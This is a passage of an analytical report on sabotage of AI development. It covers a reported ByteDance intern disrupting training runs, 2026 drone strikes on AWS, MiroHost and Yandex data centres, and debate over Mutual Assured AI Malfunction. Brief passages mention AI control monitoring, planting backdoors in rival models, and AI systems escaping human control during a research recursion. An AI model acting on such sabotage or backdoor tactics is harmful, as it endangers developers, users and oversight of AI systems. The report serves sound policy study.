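Both measures have drawbacks. Researchers change their code many times a day, and requiring someone else to approve every change will slow them down or lead them to find a way round the rule. Alerts help little in a team whose members constantly log in to one another's machines. Strict controls are also less effective against people who need wide access for their work. 字母榜 (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports that the former intern told the podcast that the colleague he was targeting could stop other people's programs openly because he had administrator rights. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the team had an access problem before the intern did anything, and an insider-threat programme that acted on complaints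 about it might have prevented what followed.

Auditing the data would not have found anything, because no public account describes the insider altering it. AI control would not have helped either, because it involves monitoring models already in use, and the damage here was to training.

Model auditing is a less clear case, because performance tests would have shown ByteDance's team symptoms it had already seen. Banerjee and Aarne's view that model sabotage is relatively easy to detect holds only in part here. The colleagues say they knew for months that training was going badly but had no reason to think somebody was causing it. A company training a new version of an established model knows roughly how well it should perform at each stage, so it can tell when something is wrong. A research team trying a new method has no such baseline, and a disappointing result may only mean that the idea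 is bad.

Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that anyone would invest substantial resources in sabotaging AI models at their current level of ability, although they expect states to become interested later. But an insider doesn't need substantial resources. The intern said he had a chatbot write the program he used, and that he acted because of a quarrel within his team.

Another Beijing case from 2024 shows how much a basic access control can matter. An engineer at a different company deleted 89 terabytes of a neighbouring department's AI data, including training material and models, according to a Hong Kong report, 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). His department had told staff they would lose access to that group of servers after moving their files, but a month later his old login still worked. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model. Deleting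 files is about the least subtle form of sabotage, yet system administrators took 17 hours to notice and stop the deletion. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

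## Strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

The ByteDance intern used his account on the machines to interfere with training, but a state at war can attack the building. Before 2026, attackers usually reached data centres over a network, as Ukrainian hackers did in 2024 when they destroyed data in a Russian centre with military ties. According to Asia Times (2026), Iran's drone strikes of 1 March 2026 were the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

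By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres around the Gulf, according to a CNN report summarised by 聯合新聞網. Goldman notes in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the United States hit one of Iran's. Russia began striking data centres in Ukraine in late September, and Ukraine hit about five in Russia in October. The cloud companies involved lost very different amounts of data, mainly because only some customers had copies outside the area under attack.

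### Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has one region in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. Drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE directly. Another struck near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, though Asia Times says it is less clear whether Iran was targeting that facility.

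*Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) describes outages in banking, aviation, logistics and stock trading. People in Dubai and Abu Dhabi reportedly woke up unable to pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps. Reuters, citing one person familiar with the situation, reported only that the outages had affected some banking operations.

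AWS then began advising customers to move their work to other regions. Most of those in Bahrain had done so by April, when a second availability zone there failed and the whole region went offline. In July, Iran again fired missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain. According to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, the Iranian regime justified the attack by saying that Amazon supplied cloud services to American military intelligence. The region had been offline for months, so the strike interrupted no service, but it may have destroyed equipment that engineers could otherwise have repaired.

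On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the UAE region's three availability zones (AZs). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes AWS as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Repairs continued in the other two UAE zones, more than six months after the first strike. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that AWS promised news on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS gave no date for reopening either region.

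In Bahrain, customers lost everything they had stored only in that region, so some news reports understate the loss by describing it as data from two facilities. The amount of data lost does not appear to be public. Most customers were working again in other regions by September, using backups or data they had copied in time. Mint distinguishes between restoring a service and recovering the information in it. For example, a shop that has lost its order history can reopen on new machines the same day without knowing which customers have paid.

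### Why the spare zones did not save the data

Cloud customers pay to keep copies in several availability zones because zones are supposed to fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, and that a failure in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A service can stop before that, because many databases accept changes only while a majority of their copies can communicate. The chance of losing at least two zones of three is

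3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

or about one in 3,400, which most businesses would still accept.

Both figures assume that the zones fail independently. That is reasonable for a broken pump or a failed power supply, but not for a war. Suppose instead that the only danger is a 1% chance of war, in which each zone has a 50% chance of being lost. The risk to any single zone halves to 0.5%, but the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800, which is 1,250 times the earlier figure. The chance of losing at least two is one in 200.

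Even this example understates the risk, because it assumes that each zone fails independently. An attacker who wants the whole region out of service can strike again at the zones that still work. Years of reliable operation in peacetime are weak evidence about this risk, because they include only the kinds of failure that the engineers designed the zones to handle.

Copies stored far from the war would have been much safer, but saving data to a distant site takes longer. A bank that must not lose a payment waits for a second site to confirm that it has stored the payment before going on. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond to a site 100 kilometres away and at least 50 to one 5,000 kilometres away. A program that stores 20 items one after another would wait at least one second for the distant site, compared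 with 20 milliseconds for the near one. To keep these delays short, providers build the zones of a region close together.

A customer can avoid the wait by sending copies to the distant site later, for instance once an hour, but a disaster may then destroy the last hour's work. Cloud providers already sell this service, but Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Chris Stokel-Walker of Scientific American that many customers don't use it because of the extra cost and technical complexity.

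The customers in Bahrain also had a warning, which independent zones do not normally provide. About a month passed between the damage to the first zone and the loss of the second, and customers who moved in that time kept their data. If an attacker had hit both zones on the same night, customers would have had no time to move.

### MiroHost's reserve abroad

Russia said Ukrainian data centres were processing intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. According to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026), one strike on a building in a Kyiv business centre killed four people and cut off internet access for 100,000 households. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* lists Parkovyi, MiroHost, Datagroup and Vodafone Ukraine among the operators with damaged facilities.

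On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a domain registrar and web host, while the staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one in 20 customers was affected, because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian machines. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that this had in effect doubled the company's capacity.

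MiroHost's case differs from Bahrain more in geography than in engineering. Its spare machines were in countries that Russia was not bombing, so the attack on Kyiv did not make them more likely to fail. The company also had about four and a half years of full-scale war to prepare, and websites are among the easiest things to move. A host needs a recent copy of the files and ordinary servers, whereas a company training an AI model would need a second cluster of specialised chips.

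### Three Yandex sites in four days

In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi service, a payment system and a cloud that many other companies use. Drones then hit one data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one belonging to the social media company VK.

| Site | Owner | Date in October | Reported effect | AI equipment |
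|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | Yandex | 8 | Whole site stopped | Two supercomputers |
| Kaluga | Yandex | 9 | Several modules stopped | None reported |
| Vladimir | Yandex | 11 | Whole site stopped | One supercomputer |
| Balakovo | Sberbank | 14 | No effect on services, according to the bank | AI hub, under construction |
| St Petersburg area | VK | 18 | No effect on services, according to the company | None reported |

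Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the network's connectivity fell to about 70% of normal and that the company moved work to its other sites, which were running normally. Three days later, Yandex had far less spare capacity. *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company told cloud customers that the platform was in emergency mode and that they should use any other recovery plans they had.

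The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports that Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centres, but not three. (Antoniuk gives the total as five.) UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, citing the Russian news outlet The Bell, reports that a person familiar with the company's systems said losing one site need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three can threaten the core services.

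Customers of online shops, supermarkets and restaurant chains that used the Yandex cloud couldn't place orders, and some Russian arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex restored most key cloud services within days, according to The New Indian Express, but the Russian business daily Vedomosti (2026) says the company regained access to its key services only at the end of October. The two reports may refer to different services. Yandex dealt with payments and transfers first and left credit products and transaction histories until later. Its taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message.

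Yandex also opened a new availability zone in 13 days, which one of its managers said normally takes months. On 10 November it announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the other 2.84%. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) treats the 2.84% as a share of everything customers had stored in the cloud, while The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. If Meduza is right, the loss was considerably larger, because some of the cloud's data must have been at undamaged sites.

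Yandex attributed the loss to damaged equipment and to customers who had no backups on its platform, and said that nobody who used its backup tools lost data. But the recovery of Yandex Disk, its file-storage service for the public, suggests that it also mattered who was responsible for backups. Cloud customers had to arrange their own, and some didn't, while Yandex itself kept copies of each Disk file at different sites. Disk users waited weeks while engineers rebuilt racks of drives and reassembled files from fragments, but by 30 November they could reach 99.99% of the data, and Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

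Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company has since turned on backups by default for new virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their software. Customers can still turn them off.

A chart from the network company Cloudflare showed a collapse in "bot" traffic from Yandex. The chart is not evidence that the strikes stopped Russian influence campaigns, as some people believed, because it counts any automated program as a bot. 24 Chasa's *Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките* summarises an analysis which found that nearly all the traffic lost from the search engine's network came from programs that index web pages. The strikes may have stopped some malicious activity on the cloud network, which had carried a wider mix of traffic, including scans for security flaws.

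### How much of the damage affected AI

Most of the documented damage was to general cloud computing. Accounts of the Gulf outages describe disruption to banks, payments and logistics, and do not mention an interrupted training run. In Russia the strikes disrupted Yandex's assistant Alisa and other chatbots. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) also names the interface that outside developers use to access YandexGPT, the company's language model, but this was one of more than 80 affected cloud services.

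The three supercomputers are the only machines for training large models that the strikes are known to have reached. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. Yandex used them to train YandexGPT. Soon after the attacks, the Russian outlet T-Invariant suggested that all three might be out of action. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, thought little could have survived and predicted that the strikes would leave Russia far behind in AI.

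Yandex contradicted this in late October, saying that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where it was setting them up again to train language models, according to the Russian investigative site The Insider (2026). Yandex has reason to minimise its losses, and no independent inspection appears to have confirmed its statement. But the earlier claims were inferred from the condition of the buildings and the usual effects of fire on electronics. It seems safest to conclude that training on these machines stopped for at least several weeks and that the extent of any permanent loss is unknown.

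The machines were also small by the standards of leading AI companies. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives their peak speeds as 29.42, 20.03 and 20.64 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second), or 70.09 in total. They use Nvidia A100 chips, each rated at 19.5 trillion calculations per second at the same precision, so the total corresponds to about 3,600 chips. Developers of leading models train on tens or hundreds of thousands of newer chips. Nobody has yet struck a cluster of that size, and the Yandex case provides little evidence about what such a strike would do.

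The chips would still have been hard for Russia to replace. The A100 is an American design under export controls, advanced chips are in short supply worldwide, and Russia must also import most of its other data-centre equipment.

A strike on a training cluster also has different consequences from a strike on a cloud region full of customers' records. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single large drive. The saved state of a training run is several times larger, but engineers can still copy it to another country. If they do so before a strike, the developer loses time and machines but not the model. How long that delay would last is a central question for the proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening their data centres.

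### When a data centre is a lawful target

Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, told Politico that a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and its destruction offers a concrete military advantage. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, which reports the interview, says he mentioned stored military secrets and military AI tools as possible grounds. Even if a data centre meets both conditions, the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

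This is hard to apply to a commercial cloud, because the same building may serve an army, a hospital and a restaurant chain. In The Intercept (2026), the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos argued that a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes is a lawful target, and that one supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract, JWCC, qualifies. Amazon is one of the companies that hold the contract, but that does not show that the Pentagon used the buildings Iran hit. Just Security found it unclear from public reporting whether any of the warring militaries had used them. It added that armies often put computers for urgent AI tasks close to the fighting, because sending data to a distant centre takes time.

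Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks the October strikes probably broke international humanitarian law. According to the Politico report, Ukraine wanted to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, which could satisfy Mačák's conditions if the sites supported them. President Zelensky described the Sasovo strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, but retaliation alone meets neither condition. Meduza has questioned whether the drones were aimed at the Sasovo data centre, because it shares an industrial site with a foundry for the defence industry.

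Some specialists want clearer legal protection. Renu Raman, who runs the cloud company Proximal Cloud, told Jain that countries should treat attacks on civilian cloud systems as violations of international law, and that operators should separate civilian from military systems. Separation would greatly strengthen a civilian site's legal position, but armed forces would have to give up the cheap, up-to-date capacity they rent from commercial providers, or the providers would have to build separate sites for them. A clear rule also helps only if the attacker respects it, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

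### Dispersal, thicker walls and who pays for them

The cost of spare capacity depends on how many sites an operator wants to be able to lose. If an operator has *n* equal sites and wants to keep all its services running after losing *k* of them, the remaining sites must carry the whole load, so the total capacity has to be

*n* / (*n* − *k*)

times what the services need. With six sites, surviving the loss of one takes 6/5, or 20% more than the minimum. Surviving the loss of three takes 6/3, which is double. This is why a company may prepare for one accident but not for a campaign, and it agrees with MiroHost's experience of having to double its capacity.

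An operator can save money by protecting only its most important services. On 2 November President Putin signed a decree that requires commercial data-centre operators in Russia to reserve 10% of their capacity for approved services that must stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns. If an operator with six equal sites lost three, it would lose 50% of its capacity, and the reserve at the other three would equal 5% of the original total. That might keep payments going, but most other customers would have to wait.

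Laws on where data may be stored can also rule out the safest places for a copy. Russia requires companies to keep data within the country, where Ukrainian drones can reach much of it, and some firms have reportedly begun moving operations abroad anyway. Gulf states have similar rules for sensitive data. In Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs proposes that Gulf states keep copies outside the Middle East while retaining legal control over them. The host country would then physically hold the data, which such laws are meant to prevent, so a government would need to trust the host a good deal.

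Strengthening the buildings seems less promising. Industry standards concentrate on keeping intruders out, and operators usually have no legal right to jam or shoot down an approaching drone. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, says that they can add screens and detection systems. Olshansky doubts that physical protection is workable in a war zone. He thinks real safety might require a site deep underground, which he considers unrealistic. An underground site would still need power and network connections from outside, and an operator might be able to afford a second ordinary site in another country for the same price.

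Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and was considering spreading out the facilities and using underground and blast-resistant construction. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that nobody had signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi more than a year after it was announced, although OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The strikes probably made leasing harder, but they may not be the only reason for the delay.

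Splitting a cluster between distant sites also slows synchronous AI training, in which chips exchange results at every step, unless the developer changes the training method. Small sites near users can answer some of their questions, but as Mint notes, they cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models. A government that disperses its AI campus may therefore make it safer for running models but less suitable for training them.

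Several governments have given data centres a special legal status. Germany classes them as critical infrastructure, as DW explains, and India does the same for those with sensitive workloads. In November, the UAE's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, also called data centres critical infrastructure in Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI*, and said protection must extend to the substations, cable routes and undersea links outside the building. ARI wants a similar designation for AI in the United States. The designation can bring inspections, public money and a place in defence plans, but Jain observes that it can't stop a drone attack. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that military planners will have to consider how to protect very large data centres if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen of them.

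Customers are bearing a good part of the cost. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that insurers were reluctant to take on some of the risks, which was making some clients reconsider their projects. Yandex amended its user agreement to exclude liability for drone attacks. It told the Russian business outlet RBC that the law already provided for such terms and that many of its services already had them. Customers of such a provider will probably have to buy insurance if they want compensation for lost data, and will have to pay for a copy stored elsewhere if they want to recover it.

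Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks to influence where companies build. Unlike large countries such as the United States and China, the Gulf states cannot place data centres far from likely conflicts. American developers face a different obstacle in local opposition. Gizmodo reports that such opposition disrupted 75 projects worth a combined $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. That figure covers the effect of grassroots campaigns on construction and does not measure how common arson or other sabotage by private groups is.

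## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage as a means of deterrence

The drones that hit data centres in 2026 were used in wars already under way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a year before the first of those strikes, proposed that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to avoid a war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

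### The argument and its premises

The argument begins with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. The most plausible route to superintelligence is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then grow until no rival could catch up. The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten everyone.

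A rival that understood this would spy on the project, then covertly degrade its training and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Because every major power can foresee this response, none should expect to finish such a project undisturbed, and so none should race ahead.

In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD. They compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope only to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a system they can verify.

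The proposal predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects anyway, and recommends that they make this safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, escalating in steps, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and not fortifying their projects too heavily. Both the prediction and the recommendation assume that rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, that sabotage works, that governments believe the threat, and that any fighting stays limited.

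### Seeing a project in time

A nuclear launch is a single event that the other side can hardly mistake. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that AI development has no such event. A developer can add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors, is a usable red line and would clearly justify disruption. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this leaves the response as late as possible. A recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and act. It might also have no clear beginning, because AI systems are gradually taking over more of the research, and a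 model trained to be good at programming is likely to be useful for AI research whether or not anyone intended it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but an AI company releasing a slightly better model may honestly believe it has crossed no line, whereas an attacker who shuts down a power grid knows the act is hostile.

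Even if rivals agreed on a line, they would still need to know who was close to it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the proposal relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised senior US officials.

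Arnold worries about errors in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that really did give China the lead. The enormous stakes make the first error more likely. Suppose that a successful strike always prevents domination. If a war costs *C* and domination by a rival costs *L*, a government that weighs only these two should strike once the probability of a real threat exceeds

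*C* / *L*

If domination is ten times as bad as the war, the threshold is 10%. A government that struck whenever the probability was just above it would be wrong about nine times in ten.

Inspections would reduce such errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can't get them until the threat is credible. He concludes that the state might have to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja see less of a problem, because a state could begin with ordinary espionage and add verification later. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show MAIM would work under those conditions.

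A developer could also hide a project. Wildeford and Delaney suggest underground sites or training spread over many locations. This would be hard at present because leading systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware that gives off a lot of heat. A commenter on their essay who defends the proposal adds that a rival could threaten to attack a large underground data centre during construction. But hiding a project gets easier as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 billion / 3⁵, or about $4 million, in five years. By then, watching large buildings may no longer help unless inspectors also know where the smaller batches of chips are.

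### Covert sabotage

The mildest attacks on the ladder are the least likely to start a war, but Abecassis expects them to slow a project, not stop it. Developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they may notice interference long before the run ends, and they can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Malware that destroys hardware also has limits. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges enriching uranium in Iran, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips come in several makes and belong to several companies, and an operator who sees some of them failing can switch off the rest.

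Abecassis has also watched teams playing the United States and China in tabletop exercises. They commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides' progress, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt it. As he says, the sample is small, and the results of such games also depend on what their designers assume about sabotage.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects covert sabotage to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check more of it for errors, leaving human saboteurs fewer openings, and as companies that take the threat seriously become harder to hack. He takes *Superintelligence Strategy* to claim that a well-resourced effort would cause a delay of at least some months, but he isn't sure it would achieve even that.

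These critics may underestimate how long a victim can take to recognise sabotage. A team whose training is going wrong may blame its own code for months, as former ByteDance staff say they did in 2024. However, sabotage that is mistaken for an accident cannot deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival would learn from early attacks that it had gone too far, and that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Even then, the rival would have to know that somebody had attacked it, and probably why.

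In a later essay, Delaney describes sabotage that might work without damaging a training run. China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. A false claim could be hard to dismiss because nobody can yet reliably prove that a large model has no backdoor.

### How long destroying the chips would delay a state

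The harshest attacks that target only AI would destroy the chips. A model published in July 2026 estimates how long this would delay the United States or China. Its central quantity is effective computing power, the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to train an AI model, the same chips provide twice as much effective computing power.

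The model starts from existing forecasts of how much computing power each country will have. It puts China's share of the world total at about 14% now and 9% by the time of the strike, assuming the United States will have cut off some of China's imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. Destroying chips also slows software progress, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The model then reruns the forecast with part of the computing power removed and calculates how much later the country reaches the amount needed to train a given level of AI.

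| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Largest data centres, 50–90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Both together | Peak not much higher, but later strikes still work |
| Both, then 90% of all new computing power every month | Longest delay |

Across all cases, the author suggests treating strikes as delaying superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In these cases, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

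A much simpler calculation shows why destroying data centres alone achieves so little. Suppose that a country has 100 units of computing power and that the total doubles every year. An attacker destroys 90 units but leaves the factories that supply new chips. The country adds 100 units in the following year, as planned, and has 110 at the end of it, which is more than before the attack. In general, the delay in reaching *X* units is

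log₂((*X* + 90) / *X*) years

The next table compares this with an attack that permanently cuts the supply of new chips by 90%, and with one that does both.

| Units needed | Delay if 90% of chips are destroyed | Delay if supply falls by 90% | Delay from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 months | none | 3.3 years |
| 200 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 400 | 4 months | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |

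Bombing the factories comes too late if the country already has enough chips for the project, and bombing the data centres has little effect if it needs many more chips. These figures leave out software and the rebuilding of factories, so they illustrate the pattern but are a poor guide to how long a real delay would last.

The defender can also reallocate its remaining computing power. In the model, a government may give 90% of it to the country's leading AI company, all for research and none for serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. Suppose the company had 25% of the country's computing power and a strike destroyed 70% of all the country's chips. The company would then receive 90% of the remaining 30%, or 27% of the original total, slightly more than it had before. A limited attack, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, could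 therefore speed up the American project instead of slowing it.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that AI research increasingly speeds itself up, which makes software improve so fast near the end that lost hardware matters less. The other is that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost. The author acknowledges that attacks would frighten investors and insurers, and that a government might not replace all their money, which would lengthen the delay. The model covers only computing power and leaves out the killing of researchers, wider damage to the power grid and the possibility that the attacked country would lose interest in the race. In the attacker's favor, it assumes that the attacker can destroy whatever share of the chips the scenario requires. No research institute appears to have published a similar estimate, so there is little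 to check this one against.

### What survives the loss of a data centre

Hendrycks and Khoja base much of their case on the vulnerability of AI hardware, which is expensive, concentrated in large buildings and dependent on a fragile supply chain. A single data centre may be easy to destroy, but the capability is much harder to eliminate because it also lies in the model's weights, the algorithms and the knowledge of the people who developed them. Published algorithms are already widely available, and a state that keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere can continue on other machines and add new chips as factories deliver them.

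The speed of a recursion still depends heavily on hardware. Running a few copies of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, but a recursion would need thousands of copies working at once, plus chips for their experiments. Strikes on server farms would therefore disrupt a recursion, the process Hendrycks and his co-authors fear most, more than the use of an existing model. Such strikes could slow a recursion but would be unlikely to end it.

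The value of a few years' delay would depend on how the two sides used it. Researchers could make AI safer and diplomats could negotiate, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja want. But according to the July 2026 model, strikes would ruin that opportunity. The defender would probably move its research into hardened sites under military control and hurry to develop weapons against the next attack, and the two governments would no longer trust each other.

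### Whether the threat would be enough

Some critics doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state even if it usually worked. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the think tank RAND, a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. It may as well try. For example, if a government values dominance at 100 and the project costs 5, and sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, racing is worth

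0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

compared with zero for holding back. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to change that decision, and a strike that only causes delay falls well short. Abecassis therefore expects attackers to end up threatening targets outside AI, which would raise the cost of racing but also the danger of war. He does allow that leaders often avoid gambles that look good on paper, particularly when they are likely to lose a huge investment.

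Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. It might also choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats specifically to a recursion. This is a reasonable defence of a policy that slows and warns a rival, but it gives up much of the original claim that the certainty of sabotage would keep states from racing at all.

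The threat must also be believed, which takes more than capability. In Mowshowitz's view, each government must be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and would act, and that its action would either succeed or lead to total war. A government could doubt this because North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it, even though the significance of a nuclear bomb is much clearer than that of an AI system. Mowshowitz considers disbelief in a real threat a central way the scheme could fail.

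### The risk of a wider war

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the US government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even hacking a data centre could risk nuclear retaliation. Chinese leaders might prefer facing American superintelligence to facing a nuclear war. Using missiles would be more dangerous still because, as Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead until it landed.

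The number of targets makes it harder to keep such an attack limited. The July 2026 model implies strikes on several dozen data centres and chip factories, and each site may have several buildings or power connections that the attacker must hit separately. China would find this almost impossible, because it has more targets to destroy in the United States and fewer forces that can reach them. China also depends on imported chips, so an attack on the factories that supply America would hurt its own AI companies. The best time to strike is early, when there are fewer targets and new chips matter most, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify a war.

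Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They say MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think that escalating in small, agreed steps is safer than the panic that would follow if states had made no plans. The second argument seems stronger, because a government can prepare for a crisis without knowing how others will feel about it, and rules for limited sabotage might help even if few people regarded sabotage as legitimate.

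Delaney tried in December 2025 to put numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give

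0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25%

On his definitions, the chance of attacks that cause such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The outcome he gave a 25% chance also requires the United States to give way. These figures are one person's judgement, and readers of his essay disagreed in both directions. One was 90% confident that China would be worried enough to attempt sabotage, but expected mainly persistent hacking and a delay of a few years at most. Another doubted that Chinese leaders would feel threatened enough to risk a war, since their own technology companies could always assure them that China was close behind.

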